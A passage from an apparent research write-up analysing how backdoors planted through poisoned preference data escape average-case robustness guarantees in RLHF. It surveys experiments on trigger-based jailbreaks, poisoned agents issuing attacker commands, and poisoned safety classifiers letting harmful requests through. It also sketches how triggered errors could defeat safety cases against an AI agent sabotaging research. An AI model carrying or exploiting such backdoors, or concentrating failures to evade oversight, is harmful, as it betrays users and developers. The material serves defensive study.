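With a single poisoned item, $\varepsilon$ is $1/N$ and the bound of $r/\varepsilon$ is no longer useful. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different argument. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to every training input, and adds one training item, a very long vector in that direction, with the desired label. To classify this item correctly, a linear model has to put some weight on the direction. The attacker can later change the model's answer on any input to the desired label by adding a large multiple of the same vector. If the clean data don't vary in that direction at all, the poisoned model and the clean one agree on every clean input. In that case, ordinary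 training produces a model much like the ideal policy described above.

Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on standard image, text and tabular datasets, using poisoned items much shorter than the theorem requires and with no visible loss of accuracy on clean data. They didn't test whether an outlier filter would catch the poisoned item. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm begins with such a filter, which seems likely to remove an item as long as the one in the theorem. But an attacker with 1,000 comparisons doesn't need such a conspicuous item.

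Results on how much preference data an attacker must corrupt are mixed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them to steer offline RLHF. It also cites a 2026 work on an attack that steers the learner towards a chosen policy by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels. So a backdoor may not be easy to plant in the running example, but the figure of 0.05 gives no reason to think it is hard.

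### When the attacker supplies the trigger

The gap weights each prompt by how often it occurs in $\rho$, but an attacker can change how often the trigger occurs in actual use. Suppose the policy answers ten million prompts a day and about ten contain the trigger by accident, a frequency $p$ of one in a million. If the attacker sends another 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, its frequency rises to $q$, about one in 10,000.

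To carry the guarantee over to the new mix of prompts, the developer has to allow for triggered prompts being about 100 times as common. This can raise the bound by a factor of up to 100, from 0.05 to 5, when the maximum reward is only 1. The guarantee carries over to large shifts only if $B$ was already tiny.

Measuring the average loss on the new mix wouldn't help much either. If the policy fails completely on all 1,010 triggered prompts, the average loss that day is about 0.0001, or one five-hundredth of the theorem's bound. The attacker has still received 1,000 harmful answers. Manoj and Blum's measure would count this as a complete success because it includes only triggered inputs.

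Some attackers need the backdoor to work only once. An agent that reads a web page containing the trigger and then emails a customer database to a stranger has done all the damage in a single task. Assigning such events a larger negative reward doesn't make the guarantee rule them out. It increases $R$, but a bound on lost reward normally grows with $R$ too, so the threshold $B/R$ stays the same.

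### When optimization finds the reward model's rare errors

Rare responses raise a separate problem from the rare prompts discussed so far, because the policy determines which responses are given. A response that almost never appears in the training data can become the one the policy always gives.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) works out when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and responses on which developers train the reward model, and let $\eta$ be the largest average error they will accept, as a share of the reward range. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper calls $D$ safe if *every* reward model with average error at most $\eta$ leads to a policy with regret below some limit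 $L$.

If $D$ gives every prompt-response pair some probability, a small enough average error $\eta$ makes $D$ safe, but how small depends on the rarest pair. For a single prompt and response, the paper's condition requires $\eta$ to be below about $0.7\,L$ times the probability of that pair, where $L$ is the limit on regret. This threshold is at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ stricter than necessary. If the rarest pair turns up once in a billion draws and $L$ is 0.5, the average error has to be below about one in three billion. Language models can produce so many different responses that most are far rarer than one in a billion.

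For a fixed $\eta$, the bound offers no protection if some bad policy uses only pairs whose total probability under $D$ is below $\eta$. A reward model can give these pairs the highest scores and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error stays below $\eta$ because the errors are so rare, but the bad policy now gets the highest reward. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Hardly any training data would look like that, so a reward model could score such answers highly without noticeably raising its training error.

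Collecting different data may not help. Suppose $\eta$ is 1% and there are more than 100 bad policies, no two of which ever use the same pair. That many seems plausible, since each policy could write harmful answers in a different style. The probabilities $D$ gives to each policy's pairs can't add up to more than 1, so at least one policy's pairs have a total probability below 1%. This holds for any $D$, so no distribution is safe.

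In RLHF, the KL penalty is supposed to stop the policy from wandering off to strange responses. Fluri and colleagues prove that it isn't enough if, for every prompt, the reference model gives some bad response a low enough probability. The reason lies in how developers train the reward model. They ask it to predict choices, and a predicted probability can't be wrong by more than 1, however extreme the score behind it. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response one time in a million. A comparison between two of its responses includes that one about twice in a million cases, so a wildly inflated score adds at most 0.000002 to the average prediction error. The KL penalty makes the policy choose responses in proportion to

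$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 over all other responses raises the probability of the rare response from one in a million to about 2%. A lead of 2 raises it to 99.8%.

Like the $pR$ argument, these theorems describe what a guarantee permits. A single bad reward model makes $D$ unsafe, however unlikely training is to arrive at it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as weak evidence about current methods, since deep learning often does better than the worst case. That is less reassuring when an attacker can write comparisons, because they can aim for exactly the error that the policy will exploit.

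None of this contradicts Mandal and colleagues, whose bound applies to the policy after optimization and whose pessimistic method is designed to handle poorly covered responses. But it does mean that a reward model's average accuracy can't replace a bound on the policy's loss. Even that bound doesn't limit the loss on triggered prompts, where optimization can turn a modest error in the reward model into the full loss of $R$.

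### The case for accepting an average

The best argument for average-case bounds is that they measure what we usually care about. If the worst outcome does harm $R$ and happens with probability $p$, the expected harm is at most $pR$, which is tiny for a rare trigger. A backdoor can hide inside the bound because its trigger is rare, and for the same reason it does little harm on ordinary prompts. People accept rare failures in nearly every other product, and a developer who spent heavily to remove a one-in-a-million fault might do more good by improving the other 999,999 responses.

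Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) sets out conditions under which this reasoning is sound. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers keep retraining the model on the inputs that actually arrive. If the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses add up. Let $m$ be the most that any single decision can cost, $j$ the number of decisions before retraining catches up, and $n$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved model, to be at most of order

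$$m\,j\,\sqrt{n}.$$

The shortfall per decision then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Christiano can prove this only for models simpler than neural networks, but he argues that something similar should hold for neural networks too. He presents the low-stakes setting as a cleaner problem to solve first, and doesn't claim that all uses of AI are low-stakes.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build on this idea for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They allow for a share $e$ of errors that training never removes, which adds a term of order $m\,e\,n$ to the shortfall. Since they can't tell which errors will remain, they treat each one as if it had the worst possible consequences. They argue that sabotaging a research project would take many bad actions, more than the agent could take in a single run at its error rate. The agent works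 in an isolated datacentre, which the developers reset after each run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm.

A trigger can defeat such an argument by concentrating the errors in a few runs. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, successful sabotage takes 50 bad ones, and the error rate is one in a million. If errors are independent, 50 will essentially never occur in the same run. But the error rate is the same if one run in a million contains the trigger and every action in that run is bad. For the argument to work, the rate would have to hold within each run, including runs whose input an attacker has chosen. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises a related worry in its research agenda. Learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, but in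 the worst case for safety, an advanced AI model controls where they occur. A person who knows the trigger has that kind of control even if the model is not advanced.

The attacker also decides when the failures happen. Retraining limits the damage only if the developer sees bad responses and reacts before many more follow. An attacker who waits for months and then uses the trigger 1,000 times in an afternoon may be finished before the next update. The low-stakes defence holds if the policy only suggests films, because those 1,000 failures hardly matter, but not if each failure moves money or reveals a password.

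Poisoned preference data undermine the retraining step. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, which gives every bad decision a low score so that training corrects it. Here the attacker has corrupted the comparisons from which developers learn the objective. If the policy gives the attacker's response to a triggered prompt, a backdoored reward model scores that response highly, and further training on those scores makes it more likely. To remove the backdoor, developers would need new, honest labels on triggered prompts, so they would first have to find such prompts.

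## When data coverage or limited capacity already excludes the trigger

The backdoored policy that fits inside $B$ is a threat only if the algorithm could return it. Some corruption-robustness theorems assume the clean data is varied enough to determine the reward model's weights, which can rule out a backdoor. The uniform-coverage theorem of Mandal and colleagues, for example, bounds an average, but its proof first bounds the error in the weights, which limits the error at every prompt. For a rare trigger, this protection depends on whether the coverage assumption can hold.

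### Two guarantees from the same regression

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method that Mandal and colleagues use to turn a reward model into a policy. It learns from numerical rewards and relies on a regression routine with two guarantees, both common in robust statistics. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the estimate, and $D$ the distribution of clean training items. If the noise has variance 1 and there is enough data for sampling error to vanish, the guarantees are

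$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| \leq c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi} \quad \text{(with coverage } \xi\text{)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle^2\big] \leq c_2\,\varepsilon \quad \text{(without)}.$$

The first guarantee bounds the weights themselves. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns it into a bound on the reward error at any prompt and response:

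$$|\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle| \leq \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|\,\|\phi(x,y)\| \leq c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}.$$

A policy that picks the highest-scoring response can overrate its choice by up to $c_1\varepsilon/\xi$ and underrate the best response by the same amount. This gives a pointwise guarantee, $\Delta(x) \leq 2c_1\varepsilon/\xi$ at every $x$. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses the same argument, with a maximum over all states and actions, although their theorem is stated for an average.

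The second guarantee doesn't require coverage, but it bounds only an average over $D$. For triggered inputs, it implies only that the mean squared error is at most $c_2\varepsilon/p$, which comes from dividing by $p$ as in $B/p$.

### What it takes to cover a rare trigger

A comparison constrains the weights only through the difference between its two responses' features, so Mandal and colleagues define coverage on those differences. Let $z$ be that difference, scaled to have length at most 1. Then $\xi$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[\langle v, z\rangle^2]$ over all unit vectors $v$.

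A feature that merely registers the trigger in the prompt has the same value for both responses and cancels out. A backdoor needs a feature that combines the trigger with some property of the response, such as "the trigger is present and this response is harmful". If $v$ points along that feature, $\langle v,z\rangle$ is zero for every comparison without the trigger and at most 1 in size for the rest. Therefore

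$$\xi \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\langle v, z\rangle^2\big] \;\leq\; p,$$

provided that honest comparisons contain the trigger as often as ordinary prompts do. The pointwise bound can't be smaller than order $\varepsilon/p$, and it is empty unless $p$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is larger than $p$, the attacker can write more triggered comparisons than all the honest annotators together.

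The next table shows both guarantees at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, omitting constants and with $\xi$ set to its maximum, $p$. An entry of 1 or more allows an error as large as the whole range of the reward.

| Share of honest data with the trigger | Error at any triggered input, with coverage ($\varepsilon/p$) | Root-mean-square error on triggered inputs, without coverage ($\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$) |
|---|---|---|
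| 50% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001% (running example) | 10,000 | 100 |

Coverage improves the bound for common triggers, but both columns reach 1 at $p = \varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues find the same crossover between two uncertainty penalties that a pessimistic algorithm might subtract from its estimates. As they made one feature vary less and less in a simulation with three features and a million data points, the penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$ grew rapidly, while the one proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ stayed moderate. But they averaged both penalties over test points from the training distribution, where inputs that rely on the low-variance feature carry little weight. At a single input that points along that feature, the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ penalty grows too.

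Mandal and colleagues' weaker coverage conditions are much easier to satisfy when triggers are rare. The relative condition number compares how strongly the target policy and the data cover each feature direction. If the trigger occurs in one in a million prompts under both, the two frequencies cancel and the ratio can be close to 1. The theorems that use these conditions therefore allow a feature that singles out a rare trigger, but they bound only the average loss, so they don't protect triggered prompts. The theorem that would protect those prompts assumes that no such feature exists.

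### Checking the constants

The uniform-coverage theorem requires $\xi \geq 5\varepsilon$. In the proof, the clean data that remain after trimming give the loss a curvature proportional to $\xi/4 - \varepsilon$, which is positive only if $\xi$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$. At $\xi = 5\varepsilon$ this factor is $\xi/20$, a fifth of its value without corruption.

The assumption limits the length of each feature vector to $L$, but the proof applies that limit to differences between feature vectors, which can be twice as long. Correcting this multiplies both the required $\xi$ and the largest $\xi$ that a rare trigger allows by four. With differences scaled to length at most 1, the condition is $p \geq 5\varepsilon$ with or without the correction.

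At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, honest annotators would have to see the trigger in at least 5% of comparisons. In the running example, they see it in one comparison in a million, which is 50,000 times less often. The condition also limits the model to 20 features, because $\xi$ must be at least 0.05 and can't exceed $1/d$.

Even then, the theorem may not give a useful bound. With $\xi = 0.05$, $L = 1$, a failure probability of 5% and the unspecified constant set to 1, it bounds the error in the weights at about 20, while the reward ranges only from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues' bound for label changes is tighter, but it falls below 1 only if $\xi$ exceeds about 0.2. If a feature is reserved for the trigger, meeting that condition would require the trigger to appear in more than a fifth of honest comparisons.

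Coverage can still exclude a rare trigger if no feature singles it out. Suppose that $\xi$ is 0.05 and that some change to the weights shifts the score difference by 1 in every triggered comparison. That change must also shift the score difference in ordinary comparisons by at least $\sqrt{0.05 - p}$, or about 0.22, in root mean square. Planting the backdoor would therefore disturb ordinary behaviour, and training on the clean data would counteract the change. The trigger's rarity no longer matters because the model cannot treat triggered prompts separately.

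### Why a better algorithm doesn't remove the limit

Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a loss of order $dH\varepsilon$ on some problem, even if its designer chooses how to collect the data. In a one-step version, there are $d$ possible responses, each with its own feature, and each observation is a reward of 0 or 1. However the designer divides the observations, some response $b$ receives at most a share $1/d$ of them. The attacker uses the whole budget on $b$, so up to a share $d\varepsilon$ of its observations can be false.

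Let another response $a$ have average reward $d\varepsilon/2$. The true average for $b$ is either 0 or $d\varepsilon$, and all other responses earn nothing. If it is $d\varepsilon$, the attacker changes the positive rewards of $b$ to 0, and the learner sees the same data in both cases. Choosing $a$ loses $d\varepsilon/2$ in one case and choosing $b$ loses $d\varepsilon/2$ in the other. Choosing at random still loses at least $d\varepsilon/4$ in one of them. In a longer task the loss can recur at nearly every step, which gives the factor $H$. (The counts vary by chance, so the full proof has the attack succeed with probability at least one in four.)

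The attacker in this proof needs to change only rewards and can plan the attack without seeing the data. Zhang and colleagues call robustness fundamentally impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 features at $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for their own measure of corruption, so a better proof could not remove the division by the coverage coefficient from their upper bound.

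This limits every value guarantee provable for this class of problems. The bound $B$ must be at least about $dH\varepsilon/4$, while a backdoor with trigger frequency $p$ adds at most $pHR$ to the gap. With $R = 1$, any trigger rarer than $d\varepsilon/4$ therefore adds less to the gap than the best possible bound. For 20 features and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this includes every trigger that appears in fewer than 5% of prompts. Proving a smaller $B$ requires further assumptions that exclude the hard problems.

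Zhang and colleagues work with numerical rewards, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons. Suppose that on triggered prompts one of two responses is better by 1, and only the triggered comparisons show which. Honest annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. The attacker can flip 23% of the triggered labels to produce an even split whichever response is better. Any algorithm can then only guess, so in one of the two cases it loses at least 0.5 per triggered prompt. The attacker can flip this many labels whenever $0.23p$ is below $\varepsilon$, which means $p$ is below about $4.3\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues' requirement of $5\varepsilon$ is therefore close to the best any method could achieve without further knowledge.

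The algorithm also can't determine from the data whether such an attack has occurred. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, one response makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and has an average observed reward of 1, while the alternative has an average of 0.5. The first response may really be that good, or its true reward may be 0 and the attacker may have rewritten every observation of it. An algorithm that learns well from clean data has to choose the first response, and loses 0.5 if that response's true reward is 0. Without full coverage, the developer has to specify in the algorithm how much corruption to allow for.

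All these arguments require two possible worlds that the learner can't tell apart. In a backdoor attack, the developer may be able to rule one of them out. The trigger is innocuous, so adding it to a prompt doesn't change which response is better. If the reward model can't represent a preference that changes when the trigger is added, the attacker can't use the trigger to create a backdoor.

### Models with no room for the trigger

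The simplest such model has features that ignore the trigger, with $\phi(x + \text{trigger}, y) = \phi(x,y)$. This would happen if the trigger were an invisible character and software removed all invisible characters before the model saw the text. The reward model then gives the same scores with and without the trigger, and any policy that sees the cleaned text responds the same way in both cases. False labels can still damage the model, but the damage appears on ordinary prompts too.

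Manoj and Blum give a more general criterion for classifiers, which they call memorization capacity. Start with the true classifier $h^*$ from a class of possible classifiers. The capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ for which the following holds. For every way of assigning a label $b_i$ to each set, the class contains some $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad P_{x \sim \rho}\big(\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big) = 1.$$

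Memorization capacity measures how many arbitrary exceptions a hypothesis class can store without making any errors on ordinary data. It can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a hypothesis class's flexibility. For a backdoor attack, the capacity is measured on sets of inputs from the data class under attack with the trigger added. If it is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists, and a capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ different triggers at once. If it is zero, no attack meets Manoj and Blum's definition of success.

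The number of poisoned items needed to plant a trigger depends on the VC dimension and on how reliably the trigger should work, but not on the amount of clean data. A developer who collects ten times as much clean data reduces the attacker's share tenfold without making the attack any harder.

Their main example is a linear classifier with more features than the data use. As in Peinemann and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a direction in which clean data don't vary. If clean inputs occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, at least $d - s$ triggers are possible. With 4,096 features and clean data in 500 dimensions, that would be at least 3,596 triggers. In terms of coverage, this is the case $\xi = 0$.

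At the other extreme, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have zero capacity on data that fill a convex region around the origin. Any two different boundaries disagree on a wedge of inputs that has positive probability, so a classifier can't store even one exception without changing its labels on such a wedge. Data that cover the whole input space don't always make the capacity zero, though. Manoj and Blum also consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch labels up to $d$ times when the true labels switch only $s$ times. Two spare switches are enough to mislabel a single point, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, even though the data cover the whole interval.

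Zero capacity is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the definition of capacity requires agreement with $h^*$ with probability 1. A classifier that errs only on a trigger with $p = 10^{-6}$ disagrees with $h^*$ on one input in a million, so the trigger doesn't count towards the capacity. Enough clean data would reveal the disagreement, and Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if it works for every amount of clean data. But a dataset of 100,000 clean examples will probably not include that trigger, so in practice it wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

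Limiting the size of the weights can help when the model class has spare capacity. Manoj and Blum consider clean data that a linear classifier can separate with a known margin, and triggers no longer than that margin. If the learner limits its weights accordingly, it can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly, and this failure reveals the attack. The same test doesn't work for preference data, because honest labels are so noisy that even an untouched dataset has no perfect fit.

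### Networks that learn their own features

Neither coverage nor zero capacity carries over easily to language models. Ye and colleagues extend coverage to arbitrary classes of functions by requiring, for any two functions $f$ and $f'$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f - f')^2\big] \;\geq\; C\,\max\,(f - f')^2.$$

The coverage condition requires that two functions that differ anywhere also differ noticeably on average, and $C$ measures how noticeably. Let $f$ be an uncorrupted reward function and $f'$ a copy that differs only on triggered inputs, which make up a fraction $p$ of the data. Their average difference is at most $p$ times their maximum difference, so $C \leq p$ for any class that contains both. A large network can probably represent such an exception for almost any short string. Ye and colleagues' bound at each initial state divides by $C$, so with 1% of rewards changed by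 1 and $C \leq 10^{-6}$, the bound is at least of order 10,000.

A developer might freeze the network, train only its last layer, and treat the frozen outputs as the features $\phi$. The developer can then measure $\xi$. The dataset also contains the attacker's comparisons, which may make a poorly covered direction look well covered, but if all differences have length at most 1, these comparisons can raise the smallest eigenvalue by at most $\varepsilon$. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the measured value therefore gives a safe estimate for the honest data, apart from sampling error. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the test allows at most 20 features, so a network with thousands will fail it.

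If training also updates the earlier layers, a good result does not rule out a backdoor. The network can learn a feature for the trigger during training, and a covariance matrix computed before training has no entry for that feature.

Adding honest comparisons that contain a suspected trigger raises the trigger's frequency. This works for one known string or a few. If each trigger has to appear in 5% of comparisons and no comparison contains more than one, 20 triggers would fill the whole dataset.

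### When training picks up the trigger

A model with enough capacity to learn a trigger won't necessarily learn it. Statistical theories of backdoors estimate when it will, under stronger assumptions about the data. These theories and the coverage argument identify the same triggers as most dangerous.

Wang and colleagues study triggers that add the same vector $\eta$ to an input's features in both the poisoned training data and the later attack. An attack succeeds if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as the error of a model trained on clean data. In one case, the features are normally distributed, a fixed share of the $n$ training items is poisoned, and the trigger points in the direction in which clean data vary least. The attack then succeeds if $\|\eta\|^2$ exceeds some constant times $\ln n$, and fails if it is below a smaller constant times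 $\ln n$.

Collecting more clean data only slightly increases the trigger length an attack requires. If the developer collects a million items instead of 100,000, the required length grows by less than 10%. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, which is the case that matters most for a large dataset with a fixed number of poisoned items.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, separate the strength of the trigger in training from its strength in use. An attacker may be able to edit training images freely but have to attack with a small sticker on a road sign. They analyse linear models with about as many features as training items. Let $a$ be the trigger's strength in training, $s^2$ the variance of clean data in its direction, and $\lambda'$ a suitably scaled penalty on large weights. For squared loss,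 a trigger that is perpendicular to the useful signal, and a small poisoned share $\varepsilon$, their formula gives the trigger direction a weight roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{s^2 + \lambda' + \varepsilon a^2}.$$

The weight rises with $a$ at first, peaks at $a^2 = (s^2 + \lambda')/\varepsilon$ and then falls. If the trigger is very strong in training, the model can fit the poisoned items with only a small weight, so a weaker trigger in use has little effect. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that longer triggers work better, because if the attacker uses the same strength in training and in use, the effect on the score is $a$ times the weight, which keeps rising with $a$. A secret word seems closer to this same-strength case, since the attacker can type exactly the word that appeared in training.

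The formula also shows that the $\varepsilon/\xi$ ratio matters in ordinary training. At $a = 1$ and with a negligible penalty, the trigger has half of its maximum effect when $s^2 = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, it has a sixth of its maximum effect when $s^2 = 5\%$ and 99.99% when $s^2 = 10^{-6}$. A penalty with $\lambda' = 5\%$ would weaken the trigger as much as a clean variance of 5% does, but it would also shrink the weights on useful features that vary little.

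Flynn and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack again worked best when the training trigger was moderately strong and lay in a direction where the data varied little. Accuracy on clean images rose as the training trigger became stronger, so a developer tracking only that figure would have seen an improvement. The theory covers linear models and normally distributed data, so for language models it is better evidence about which triggers to worry about than about how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs.

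### Deciding whether coverage excludes a trigger

For a given theorem and model, the following checks settle whether the assumptions already exclude a trigger.

1. Find out whether the model can respond to the trigger at all. If preprocessing removes it before both the reward model and the policy see the text, results on ordinary prompts carry over. For a network that trains all its layers on raw text, assume that it can respond.

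2. If the features are fixed, scale their differences to length at most 1, compute the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and subtract $\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues' theorem needs the result to be at least $5\varepsilon$. With more than $1/(5\varepsilon)$ features it can't be.

3. If the model can single out the trigger, compare $p$ in honest comparisons with $\varepsilon$. Below about $4\varepsilon$, no algorithm can guarantee good behaviour on triggered prompts from the comparisons alone. The developer needs a smaller $\varepsilon$, more honest examples of that trigger, or a justified assumption that the trigger never changes which response is better.

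4. If coverage does hold, put $\xi$ into the bound on the weights, with all its constants. The theorem limits the loss at every prompt, triggered or not, only if the result is smaller than the range of the reward.

In the running example, the policy is a language model that reads raw text, $\varepsilon$ is 10,000 times $p$, and the developer doesn't know which string to add to the data. Coverage therefore does not exclude the trigger, and the guarantee of 0.05 does not constrain the policy's behaviour on triggered prompts.

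## What poisoning experiments show and what test sampling misses

Experiments can test whether training on poisoned data produces the backdoor that the guarantee permits. Since 2023, researchers have built many backdoored language models, and most behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared. How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends heavily on the kind of training.

### The first jailbreak planted through human feedback

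Rando and Tramèr were the first to show that false comparisons can plant a general-purpose jailbreak through RLHF. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, applying the "SUDO" attack to 0.5% to 10% of the comparisons. They measured how often each model scored the harmless response above the harmful one on about 2,200 test conversations with the trigger and the same number without it.

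| Poisoned share of comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so 212 false comparisons are enough to make the trigger reverse the ranking more often than not. At 10% the reversal is almost complete. If the trigger flipped all of the smaller model's judgements, its accuracy would fall from 74.1% to 25.9%, and the measured figure is 27.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stays within two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's throughout, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversations would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

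An attacker also needs the fault to pass from the reward model to the policy, and this proved much harder. At both model sizes, the trigger made the policy give harmful answers only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. This suggests that the attacker in the running example, who has 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, could reverse the reward model but might not reach the policy. However, 3% was enough when the researchers trained the policy for two passes over the data instead of one. It was also enough when all the poisoned prompts concerned a single topic, murder, though the backdoor then had little effect on other topics.

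Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small attacks because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators. Their set-up helps the attacker by reusing the annotators' prompts to train the policy, so the trigger appears often in training and the policy earns a high score each time it complies. With fresh prompts, the trigger would almost never appear, and the policy might never learn to respond to it.

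### Other models and other training stages

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models with direct preference optimization. One attack poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic. With the trigger present, the frequency of these mentions, averaged over four such targets, rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Without the trigger, it changed by less than two points in most models, but by about seven in Llama-2-13b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

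The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. With the question "What do you think?" as the trigger, Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla 6 percentage points more often than a clean model, and with "SUDO" it did so 97 points more often. This fits the coverage argument, because ordinary prompts sometimes end by asking what the model thinks and almost never contain "SUDO". It also means that an attack's failure with one trigger is poor evidence that it will fail with another.

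Some backdoors also activated on inputs the attacker had not chosen. Fu and colleagues planted one that made answers less helpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. It also worked for 2026 and 2027, which appeared nowhere in the poisoned data, but not for 2020 or 2021. When the trigger was "What do you think?", paraphrases had a weaker but often noticeable effect. The trigger frequency $p$ therefore has to count every input that sets off the behaviour, and there can be more of these than the attacker intended.

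Many models now train on verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned items to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. After training on mathematics, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 76% of harmful requests with the trigger, against 11% for the same model trained on clean problems. The poisoned model's safety score without the trigger fell by half a point, and its mathematics score rose slightly. The trigger was a long passage of instructions, which a filter could spot more easily than a single word. Of the training methods they compared, RLHF was the hardest to backdoor, in line with Rando and Tramèr's result. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, needed only about 50 poisoned items.

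A backdoor can be in place before preference learning starts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they first trained their models, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. All the later training data, including the comparisons, was clean. The most effective trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts with such a path. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13%. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

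Preference training on clean comparisons lowered the path backdoor's success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command, and their general benchmark scores matched those of clean models. None of the comparisons were corrupted ($\varepsilon = 0$), so this doesn't count as an attack under a theorem about corrupted comparisons. The trigger also shows that $p$ and $q$ can differ without any effort from the attacker, because paths with the company's name are rare in general traffic but may be common on that company's own machines.

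### When a fixed number of poisoned items is enough

Corruption-robustness theorems measure an attacker's strength by the share of the data the attacker corrupts. For backdoors, several experiments suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models received proportionally more text, as they would in practice. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests unless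 the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items barely changed the number of poisoned items the attack needed.

An Anthropic study found a similar result for constitutional classifiers, which are models that screen requests to an AI system and block dangerous ones. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 poisoned examples let through nearly every harmful request with the trigger, whether the training set had 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 items. They also tested the attack on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, with a single run for each number of poisoned examples. In those runs, 32 examples let through 67 of 100 harmful requests, and 128 let through all 100. Guo and colleagues likewise found that 200 poisoned items worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes.

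If the attacker needs a fixed number $k$ of corrupted comparisons, the corrupted share $\varepsilon = k/N$ shrinks as the developer collects more data. The proven bound then improves even though the backdoor works as well as before. The table scales up the running example, with $k = 1{,}000$ and a bound of 0.05 at the original size. It assumes that the attack keeps working with the same 1,000 comparisons.

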